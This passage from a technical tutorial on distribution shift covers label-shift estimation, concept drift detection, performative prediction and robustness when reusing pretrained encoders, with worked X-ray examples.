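4. Test the second classifier on source examples with known labels, and keep the settings that give the lowest error.

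If the predicted labels are mostly noise, the second classifier will do badly. But the procedure can miss consistent mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' example with the shifted numbers, the first classifier gets every target label wrong. If the second one uses the same alignment, it makes the same swap in reverse and gets every source label right, so the procedure would give the first classifier the best possible score.

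*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) compared many adaptation methods and ways of choosing their settings. When target labels were used to choose the settings, the methods differed less than earlier papers had suggested. Choosing settings without those labels lowered accuracy by much more than the differences between methods. A hospital with no target labels should therefore probably worry more about how to choose the settings than about which method to use.

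A modest number of target labels can make adaptation unnecessary. Ben-David and colleagues calculated how best to combine many source labels with a few target labels, for a case modelled on their product reviews. With about 3,130 or more labelled target reviews, their upper bound on the error was lowest when training ignored the source data, however much there was. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the calculation minimises the bound rather than the error itself. A hospital with a few hundred labelled images could still use them to choose settings or to check the finished classifier, but it would need separate images for each.

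## Can a model be corrected when only the class proportions change?

A model can be corrected without any target labels if the change is label shift, meaning that P(y) has changed but P(x|y) has not. In medical diagnosis, for example, sick and healthy patients each look as they did before, so the classifier misses the same share of sick patients and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. Any change in the share of positive predictions must therefore come from a change in the share of sick patients.

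In the X-ray example, the classifier predicts pneumonia for 88.9% of the patients who have it (the true-positive rate, TPR) and for 18.2% of those who don't (the false-positive rate, FPR). If a share π of the target patients have pneumonia, the share of positive predictions is

s = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

The hospital can observe s by running the classifier on unlabelled images. Solving for π gives

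π = (s − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

After the label shift, 32.3% of predictions are positive, so π = (0.323 − 0.182) / (0.889 − 0.182) = 0.20. Using the share of positive predictions as the estimate would put the proportion of sick patients at 32.3%, but 14.5 of those 32.3 percentage points are false alarms. Estimating class proportions is a research field called quantification, and the naive count is its usual baseline. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls the naive count "classify and count" and the corrected version "adjusted classify and count".

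### Many classes

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes with black-box shift estimation, which needs only a classifier's predictions. Let C be the confusion matrix on held-out source data, so that C_ij is the probability that the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j. Let w_j = Q(y=j)/P(y=j) be the factor by which class j has become more or less common. Because the error pattern within each class is fixed,

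Q(f(x)=i) = Σⱼ P(f(x)=i | y=j) · Q(y=j) = Σⱼ C_ij wⱼ

If μ lists the shares of each prediction in the target, then μ = Cw, and so

w = C⁻¹μ

For the X-rays, the two equations are 0.40w₁ + 0.10w₀ = 0.323 and 0.05w₁ + 0.45w₀ = 0.677. The solution is w₁ = 0.20/0.45 ≈ 0.44 for pneumonia and w₀ = 0.80/0.55 ≈ 1.45 for its absence.

The idea is much older than the name. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described the confusion-matrix method in 2002 as already standard. Lipton and colleagues added a bound on the error. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and k classes, the squared error in w is, with high probability, at most a constant times

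(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where σ is the smallest singular value of C. It is close to zero when the predictions hardly distinguish some of the classes.

Sampling error can also produce impossible answers. If only 15% of a small batch of X-rays came out positive, the formula would put the share of sick patients at −5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) instead adds a penalty that pulls all the weights towards 1, the value that corresponds to no shift.

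### Re-weighting the predictions

Once the hospital has w, it can correct the classifier's probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new P(y|x) = w_y P(y|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ P(j|x)

For an image with high shadow, the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.80 to (0.44 × 0.80) / (0.44 × 0.80 + 1.45 × 0.20) = 0.55. For low shadow, it falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The formula needs no retraining. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained their classifier on weighted examples, but Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of such weights can fade in deep networks.

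Both probabilities stay on the same side of one half, so the predictions and their accuracy don't change. But if pneumonia had fallen to 10% of patients, the corrected probability for high shadow would be 0.35, and the classifier would predict "healthy" for everyone. Accuracy would rise from 82.5% to 90%, while the share of pneumonia patients it detects would fall from 89% to zero. A hospital that worries more about missed cases should keep the corrected probabilities and lower the threshold for a positive prediction. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), citing earlier work, treats the decision rule as a separate step from recalibration when prevalence changes.

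### Expectation-maximisation

Black-box shift estimation, in its basic form, treats a prediction made with 51% confidence like one made with 99%. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves, an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the source's class proportions as a first guess.
2. Re-weight the probabilities for every target image with the formula above, using the current guess.
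3. Average the re-weighted probabilities over all the target images. This average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For the X-rays, the estimated share of pneumonia starts at 45%, falls to 32.6%, 26.9%, 24.0% and 22.4%, and converges to 20%. Each round makes the observed images more likely under the estimated proportions. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might get stuck at a local maximum, but Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so this can't happen.

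EM needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 80% of the source images given a 0.8 probability of pneumonia should show it. Neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the X-ray classifier reported 0.95 and 0.02 instead of 0.80 and 0.10. Its predicted labels would be the same, so the confusion matrix would still give 20%, but EM would converge to about 30%.

Developers can recalibrate a classifier on held-out source data. Temperature scaling divides every class score by the same constant, which makes the classifier more or less confident overall. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds an offset for each class, so that the average predicted probability of each class can match its frequency. The table gives Alexandari and colleagues' median squared errors in w on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 10,000, for a severe simulated shift and 8,000 target images. The black-box version in the table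 uses predicted probabilities in its confusion matrix.

| Calibration | EM | Black-box shift estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.3 | 9.1 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 2.2 | 10.4 |

With bias correction, EM generally had the lowest error across the datasets, though the two methods were nearly equal under mild shifts. Calibration also improved the final predictions. On retinal photographs, when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias correction.

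Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explained why EM is more accurate than black-box estimation. They proved that EM converges to the right proportions if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible, a condition black-box estimation also requires. When they gave EM only the information in a confusion matrix, it performed about as well as black-box estimation. EM's advantage therefore comes from the finer detail in the classifier's probabilities, not from its way of fitting the proportions. With that detail, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

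### How tests simulate label shift

Most of these comparisons use artificial shifts. The tester chooses new class proportions and draws test images at random within each class to match them. The proportions often come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. A smaller value of its parameter α tends to make the shares more uneven. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) shows sample draws for ten classes. With α = 0.1, one class got 44% of the images and three others got practically none, while with α = 10 every class got between 6% and 13%.

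Drawing at random within each class keeps P(x|y) the same. EM and black-box estimation both assume this, so a hospital can't infer from a low error on this test how well they would work if the images changed too. González and colleagues tested six quantification methods, including EM, under several kinds of shift. Many that handled label shift well were not robust to the other kinds, and none was robust to all of them.

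The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' new method. It counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then takes the remaining images in order of confidence and re-weights each one using the proportions counted so far. On CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected calibration, α = 1 and 2,500 validation images, its estimates had less than half the squared error of EM's, but the label shift was exact. Better estimates also didn't reliably give better classifiers. At α = 0.1, re-weighting raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered the average share of each class that the classifier recognised, as in the earlier example where it stops predicting pneumonia. At larger values of α, accuracy hardly changed. Alexandari and colleagues found gains of nearly six points at α = 0.1 and two at α = 1 on the same dataset, so the size of the benefit isn't settled.

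### When the images change too

During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed together with treatment protocols, the age of patients and the virus itself. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give this example to motivate relaxed label shift, in which P(y) may change by any amount and P(x|y) by a limited amount:

max over y of D(P(x|y), Q(x|y)) ≤ ε

where D is a distance between distributions and ε is small. They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables whose domains already differ, such as photographs and sketches, and resampled the targets to change their class proportions as well. This gave 560 pairs of source and target, on which they tested 13 domain adaptation methods. P(x|y) differs naturally in these tests, though the change in proportions is still simulated, and nobody can easily check how small ε is.

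Many adaptation methods improved on ordinary source training when the proportions stayed about the same. Under the most severe shifts, nearly all of them did worse than it. The failure of DANN was expected, since aligned representations force errors when class proportions differ, but methods that don't align domains, such as Tent, failed too. Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to each method:

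1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that its classes are equally common, and do the same for the target using the classifier's current predictions.
2. After training, estimate the target's proportions with a label-shift method and re-weight the classifier's probabilities.

Together the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions hadn't shifted. They also beat methods designed for relaxed label shift. No combination was best everywhere, and on text, ordinary source training with re-weighting did best overall. So label-shift estimates can be useful even when their assumption is false, but there is no general account of which changes in P(x|y) they tolerate. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) offers some theoretical support for the robustness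 observed in maximum-likelihood estimation, the approach behind EM.

Other researchers have weakened the assumption that only the class proportions change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the change in class proportions depend on chosen features, for example when an outbreak mainly affects older patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a model that covers both covariate shift and label shift.

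### Where the correction breaks

A classifier that barely distinguishes the classes gives useless estimates of their proportions. With random samples of 1,000 X-rays, the share of positive predictions typically varies by about 1.5 points. Dividing by TPR − FPR = 0.707 turns this into an error of about 2 points in π. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.50, the error would be about 32 points. If a classifier with many classes confuses only a few of them, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging those few, which loses their separate proportions but preserves the other estimates.

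New classes cause an error that more data can't fix. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia and another 10% have a new lung disease, which the classifier labels as pneumonia nine times out of ten. The formula then puts pneumonia at 30%. A mismatch can also come from the labelling standard. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a case where the target's standard couldn't represent one of the classes. The estimation and detection procedures it tested didn't detect the mismatch, so researchers had to learn of it from the documentation of the patient group.

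If the appearance of images within a class changes, correcting the model can be worse than leaving it uncorrected. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that tumours may look different on different scanners, and *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) considers fixed P(x|y) often too strong an assumption for hospitals with different equipment. The ageing detector, for example, records some high shadows as low. Although 45% of patients still have pneumonia, only 37.5% of predictions are positive, so the formula estimates that 27% have it. Re-weighting then lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia for low-shadow images from 0.10 to 0.05, but the true probability has risen to 0.24.

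Lipton and colleagues propose re-weighting the source images with the estimated w and comparing them with the target images. If label shift holds, the two sets should match apart from sampling error. This check would miss the ageing detector when the only input is high or low shadow, because some value of π reproduces the observed share exactly. Whole images offer more to compare. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* combines a classifier's outputs with features from an encoder trained without labels, and could distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. A few labels would give more direct evidence, since about 100 confirmed pneumonia cases from the ageing detector would let the hospital see that the true-positive rate had fallen.

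## What can be done when the right answer for the same input changes?

A developer needs new labels or outside knowledge when the labelling rule changes, because the inputs may look the same as before. In the X-ray example, concept shift lowered accuracy from 85% to 65% with no change in the images. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such changes in two domains, and its label-free measures, such as the model's uncertainty and the disagreement between models, did not change at all.

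With labels, the hospital can easily detect a 20-point fall in accuracy. In random samples of 100 X-rays, an accuracy of 85% typically varies by about 3.6 points, so a result near 65% would stand out. The hospital may learn of the change even sooner if a health authority announces a revised criterion. It would then also know the date of the change and might be able to relabel its old images from patient records.

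### Real and virtual drift

Data-stream researchers call changes over time concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes real drift, in which P(y|x) changes, from virtual drift, in which only P(x) changes. In its example, a reader looking for a flat finds articles about houses relevant and articles about holiday homes irrelevant. If a new editor changes the writing style, the same topics stay relevant, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the relevant and irrelevant topics swap, which is real drift.

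Real drift doesn't always require a new classifier. In the X-ray example, label shift changed P(y|x) but not the best prediction for each input. Virtual drift can also do harm, as covariate shift did in the same example.

Drift also varies in speed and pattern. It is sudden when a factory replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, and incremental when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new rules alternate for a while, as when a reader whose interests are changing keeps returning to housing news. Recurring drift brings back an earlier rule, often with the seasons. Old data are misleading after a sudden change, but may become useful again if the drift recurs.

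### Detecting drift from errors

Most detectors monitor a model's errors during test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation:

1. The model predicts the label of the next example.
2. The true label arrives, and the tester records whether the prediction was right.
3. The model learns from the example and moves on to the next one.

Every example is a test before it becomes training data, so the tester doesn't need to set aside a separate test set.

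The drift detection method, from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), signals drift when the error rate rises too far above its lowest level. Let p be the share of errors in the i examples so far, with standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). The detector stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. Then

warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

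alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose the lowest error is 10%, after 1,000 examples. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, which sets the warning level at 11.9% and the alarm level at 12.8%. If the model starts getting 30% of examples wrong, p + s reaches the warning level after about 49 more examples and the alarm level after about 104. At the alarm level, the developer replaces the model with one trained on the examples since the warning, here about 55. If the error falls back before reaching the alarm level, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm and the developer keeps the model.

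Because p averages over the model's whole history, the detector reacts slowly after a long stable period and can miss small changes altogether. If the error rose permanently from 10% to 12% after the first 1,000 examples, p + s would normally never reach 12.8%.

ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, keeps a window of recent results and looks for a point where the average changes. For each way of cutting the window into n₀ older and n₁ newer results, it compares the two error rates. If they differ by more than

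ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ), with n = n₀ + n₁

it drops the older part. The threshold is larger when either part is small, because a small sample can have an unusual average by chance. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality that if nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most δ. (The survey by Gama and colleagues prints a threshold smaller by a factor of √2, for which the inequality doesn't give this guarantee.)

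The table shows how many labelled examples each detector needs after the error jumps from 10% to 30%, if errors occur at exactly the expected rate and δ = 0.05.

| Stable examples before the change | Drift detection method | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 104 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 308 | 174 |

ADWIN's detection delay hardly depends on the length of the history, because it compares newer results with older ones instead of averaging over both. But to keep its guarantee against false alarms, it would need about 39,000 examples on each side of the change to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%.

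### Late labels and false alarms

These delays are measured in labelled examples, and the labels may also arrive late. Suppose a hospital takes 20 X-rays a day and confirms each diagnosis after 60 days. The delay of 104 examples then becomes 65 days, during which the classifier handles about 1,300 X-rays. If the hospital confirms only one image in ten, the alarm comes after 112 days. *STUDD* (2021) points out that labels may never arrive. Yet most published detectors need them immediately, according to *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* by Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024).

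A detector can reduce the need for labels by monitoring the inputs or the model's confidence, but many of the changes it finds will be harmless. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that alerting on every change in the inputs produces many false alarms. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) reduces false alarms by requesting labels to confirm a change after a label-free test flags it. This method can't catch a change in P(y|x) that doesn't affect the inputs, because the label-free test wouldn't trigger a request for labels.

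Errors are an imperfect signal too. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that many leading error-based detectors both miss real changes and raise false alarms. A model's error can rise under virtual drift and can fall during real drift if the model is still learning. In a simulation in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018), the error fell while the true boundary between two classes kept rotating, because a continuously updated model was catching up with the boundary.

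### Streams with known change points

Researchers generate artificial streams because they need to know when the drift happened to measure delays and false alarms. In the stream SINE1, each input is a random point in a square, and points below a sine curve are positive. After 1,000 examples the labels swap, which is pure concept shift. For gradual drift, the generator mixes examples from the old and new rules for a while, steadily increasing the share from the new one.

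Gama, Medas and colleagues tested their detector on SINE1 and seven similar streams. On SINE1, it cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. The error without the detector was close to that of guessing because the old and new labels contradicted each other. On other streams the detector made little difference, especially for a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. The detector also raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, which shouldn't contain drift.

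*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, June 2026) compared 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones. On a sine stream with three sudden changes, an adaptive random forest, which uses the ADWIN detector to decide when to replace its weaker decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.98. Of the 11 detectors paired with a single tree, ten scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Those ten may still have detected the changes, because the single trees may have had too little recent data to relearn from with a window size of 50. The paper doesn't report detection delays or false alarms, although the change points were known.

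### A benchmark where false alarms help

Artificial changes such as swapped labels are more drastic than most real ones, so researchers also use recorded streams of real data. The best known is Electricity, which contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours.

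On the Electricity benchmark, a predictor that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label is right 85.3% of the time, as Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*. It would be right only 51% of the time if the labels were independent, but a price that is above its daily average now will probably still be above it in half an hour. Of 17 published results she collected, 11 were worse than repeating the last label.

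Žliobaitė also showed that useless drift alarms raise accuracy on the Electricity data. Suppose a classifier always predicts the most common label since its last restart, and a detector restarts it by raising alarms at random. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every example, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. High accuracy on Electricity is therefore poor evidence that a detector works.

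Researchers still use the Electricity dataset. The model in *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) settles at an error of about 14.6%, which the paper presents as a sign that it adapts to drift, but repeating the last label gives an error of 14.7%. *AIBL* (2026) also uses Electricity for test-then-train evaluation, but doesn't report how quickly its method recovers from drift because the dataset has no marked change points.

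*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) cites earlier work that traced one change in the data to 2 May 1997, when trade with neighbouring regions began and three inputs that had been constant started to vary. Detectors can find this change without labels, which makes it a poor test for concept shift.

### Retraining, forgetting and ensembles

The simplest response to drift is to retrain on recent examples only. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA algorithms, from 1996, did this with a sliding window. With a short window, the model adapts quickly but is less accurate in stable periods, and a long window has the opposite effect. Detectors such as ADWIN avoid this tradeoff by shortening the window only when they detect a change.

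Developers can also reduce the influence of old examples gradually, by giving an example that is j steps old the weight exp(−λj). With λ = 0.01, an example loses half its weight every 69 steps. This suits slow drift, but after a sudden change the old examples still bias the model towards wrong answers for some time.

An ensemble keeps several models and changes how much each one counts. The accuracy weighted ensemble trains a new model on each block of data and gives model k the weight

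w_k = MSE_r − MSE_k

MSE_k is the average of (1 − the probability that model k gives to the correct class)² on the newest block, and MSE_r is the same error for a model that predicts from the class proportions alone. With two equally common classes, MSE_r is 0.25. A model with an error of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the ensemble drops any model whose error is 0.25 or more. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) recommends storing old models rather than deleting them if the drift may recur.

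All of these methods apply to a whole network, but a developer can also keep the encoder fixed and update only the head. With two classes and ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the head has 2,049 parameters to fit, while the whole network has about 25 million, so updating the head should take far fewer labels. Each image's vector also stays the same, so the developer can store the vectors of old images and reuse them when the labels change.

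Retraining the head alone works only if the representation contains the information the new rule depends on. If the labels swap, reversing the signs of the head's weights corrects every prediction. But suppose the revised pneumonia criterion also requires a faint marking that the encoder discards, keeping only whether shadow is high or low. The best head then predicts "healthy" for everyone and is right 75% of the time, however many new labels it is trained on. To do better, the hospital would have to retrain the encoder.

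### Tests over calendar time

Another way to test for drift is to train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) does this for six tasks. The table compares how well models with ordinary training perform on new examples from the training years and on examples from later years.

| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from American yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% |
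| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News category from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The average drop is 11.5 points, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 20%. None of the 12 other methods, which included CORAL and several kinds of continual learning, was consistently better than ordinary training. Updating the model year by year raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to about 50%, but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to about 44%.

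These tasks mix real and virtual drift. The changes in hairstyles and clothes in yearbook photographs are mainly virtual drift. But papers on attacking neural networks moved from computer security towards machine learning, so similar titles came to have different labels. The scores can't show how much of each loss comes from a change in P(y|x).

Pretraining didn't prevent the losses on text, since the models for headlines and titles started from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Yao and colleagues also cite Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models got worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written. Larger models face real drift when asked a question whose answer changes, such as who holds a political office. Adding the date and a current document to the question gives the model the missing outside knowledge without retraining it.

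The alternative is to keep training the model. In *TiC-LM* (2025), Li, Armandpour and colleagues updated language models on 114 successive snapshots of the web. When they mixed some older text into each update, the models used 2.6 times less computation than models retrained from scratch and predicted general web text about as well. Predicting text well is only indirect evidence that a model gives the new answer to a question instead of the old one.

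### When the model causes the change

Sometimes the model itself changes the right answer. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from using a model with parameters θ, and define its performative risk as

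PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it would return the same model. A model can meet one condition but not the other.

A version of Perdomo and colleagues' own example shows why. Suppose there are two equally common groups of applicants, with default rates of 70% and 30% before the bank uses any model. Once it does,

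P(default) = original rate + ¼ (prediction − ½)

The bank first predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default, but 75% do. It retrains and predicts 75%, and the default rate rises to 76.25%. Each round of retraining closes three quarters of the remaining gap, until the prediction and the default rate are both 76.7%. This model is stable, with a mean squared error of 0.179.

If the bank instead predicted 90% for the riskier group and 10% for the other, the default rates would be 80% and 20%. These predictions estimate the default rates less accurately, but the mean squared error is lower, at 0.170, because individual outcomes have become easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this steering, as opposed to learning. Here, steering lowers the error by causing more defaults in the riskier group, so a low performative risk isn't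 necessarily good for the people concerned.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. For example, drivers may fill a road that a navigation app predicts will be clear, then avoid it once the app predicts congestion. Retraining on each day's traffic could make the app alternate between these two wrong predictions forever.

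Even when retraining converges, the bank can't tell from the new labels whether another model would do better, because those labels come from a population responding to the current model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause even when its performative risk is as high as possible. To find a better model, the bank would have to estimate how applicants respond to different predictions, for example by varying the interest rates it offers.

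## What happens to robustness when a representation is reused for a new task?

A hospital with an X-ray encoder trained to recognise pneumonia might reuse it to find broken ribs, for which it has only a few hundred labelled images. Pan and Yang (2010), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, call this inductive transfer because the target task differs from the source task and some target labels are available. Domain adaptation belongs to what they call transductive transfer, where the task stays the same, the domain changes and the target has no labels.

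With labelled images, the hospital can train a new head and measure its accuracy. But those images probably all come from its own scanner, so good accuracy on them doesn't show that the rib classifier will work elsewhere or resist an attack.

### Testing a reused encoder

A linear probe trains a new linear head on a frozen encoder. It measures how well the new task can be performed using only weighted sums of the encoder's features. A low score doesn't prove that the features lack the necessary information, because they may encode it in a form that a linear head can't use.

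Full fine-tuning updates every weight, starting from the pretrained values. It usually gives higher clean accuracy, but with enough data, training can build new features. Fine-tuned accuracy therefore measures how good a starting point the encoder is, not what it already contained.

Few-label transfer uses linear probing or fine-tuning with only a handful of examples per class, so it works best with encoders that already separate the new classes well. A linear probe can outperform fine-tuning when labels are very scarce. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

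Any of these tests can also measure robustness if the tester adds shifted or attacked images from the new task. For example, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) trains models with few labels and tests them on shifted data, such as tissue slides from a new hospital.

### Is the encoder or the head at fault?

When a classifier fails to recognise a boat in a car park, the encoder may have discarded information about the boat, or the head may rely too much on the presence of water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these explanations by keeping the encoder and replacing the head.

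The main test was Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so only 240 of the 4,795 images have a mismatched background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation and test sets.

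Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the usual score is

worst-group accuracy = min over groups G of Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) from G

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Last-layer retraining works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way. Here it was a ResNet-50 already pretrained on ImageNet.
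2. Freeze the encoder and discard the head.
3. Take equally many validation images from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new linear head to their representations, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random selections and average the heads.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the mean weights each group by its frequency in the training data, where the background is a useful clue. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst groups, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and required a group label for every training image.

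The encoder had therefore learned to recognise the birds. In a related experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without any mismatched images. With its original head, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The head did use the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

A head can also ignore useful features almost completely. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, above a harder one, and made both agree with the label throughout training. The networks relied on the easy digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new head still classified the images well when the harder one was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less reliable when the harder one was a car or a truck, so the encoder probably contributed to the failure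 there.

The new head needs labelled images in which the correlation is broken, and someone has to know which correlation to break, so these results don't mean that ordinary networks are robust to changes of background. Pretraining may also have helped on Waterbirds, since ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes. The gains were smaller on some other tasks. For detecting toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to only 70.1%.

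Some shifts require a different encoder as well as a new head. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on versions repainted to remove their natural texture. Accuracy on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from training the whole network on the same images. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, retraining the head raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, compared with 45.7% from training the whole network.

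### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can change the encoder in ways that help on the training distribution and do harm elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a network of two linear layers. In a small version of their argument, the encoder computes one feature from two inputs, and the head multiplies it by v:

z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, prediction = v · z

Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero, but in the shifted data it varies.

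A linear probe can change only v. It learns v = 2, which is correct for all inputs, including those it never trained on.

Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say v = 0, and changes v and b₁ together but leaves b₂ fixed, because x₂ is zero in every example. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60, where their product is 2. The network then makes no errors on familiar data, but it adds 1.25x₂ where it should add 2x₂, because the head has adjusted to a feature that changed along x₁ but not along x₂.

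If fine-tuning starts from the probe's head instead, with v = 2, the error is already zero, so nothing changes. This suggests a remedy: train the head first, then fine-tune the whole network. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts, with encoders such as CLIP and MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
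|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with the linear probe, fine-tuning gained about two points on familiar data and lost about seven on shifted data. The loss was 18 to 24 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a shift from sketches to other styles, but averaged just over one point on the other seven shifts. Fine-tuning did better than the probe on two very small shifts, ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. This fits the theory, which predicts that fine-tuning will do worse only when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good.

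The theory also predicts that stopping early won't fix the problem. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate for fine-tuning by accuracy on the shifted test data, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% accuracy on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

Direct evidence that fine-tuning distorts representations is weaker. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images only 13% further than those of shifted images. Training the head first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size. This result supports the remedy more strongly than it supports the exact explanation.

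### Averaging the old and new weights

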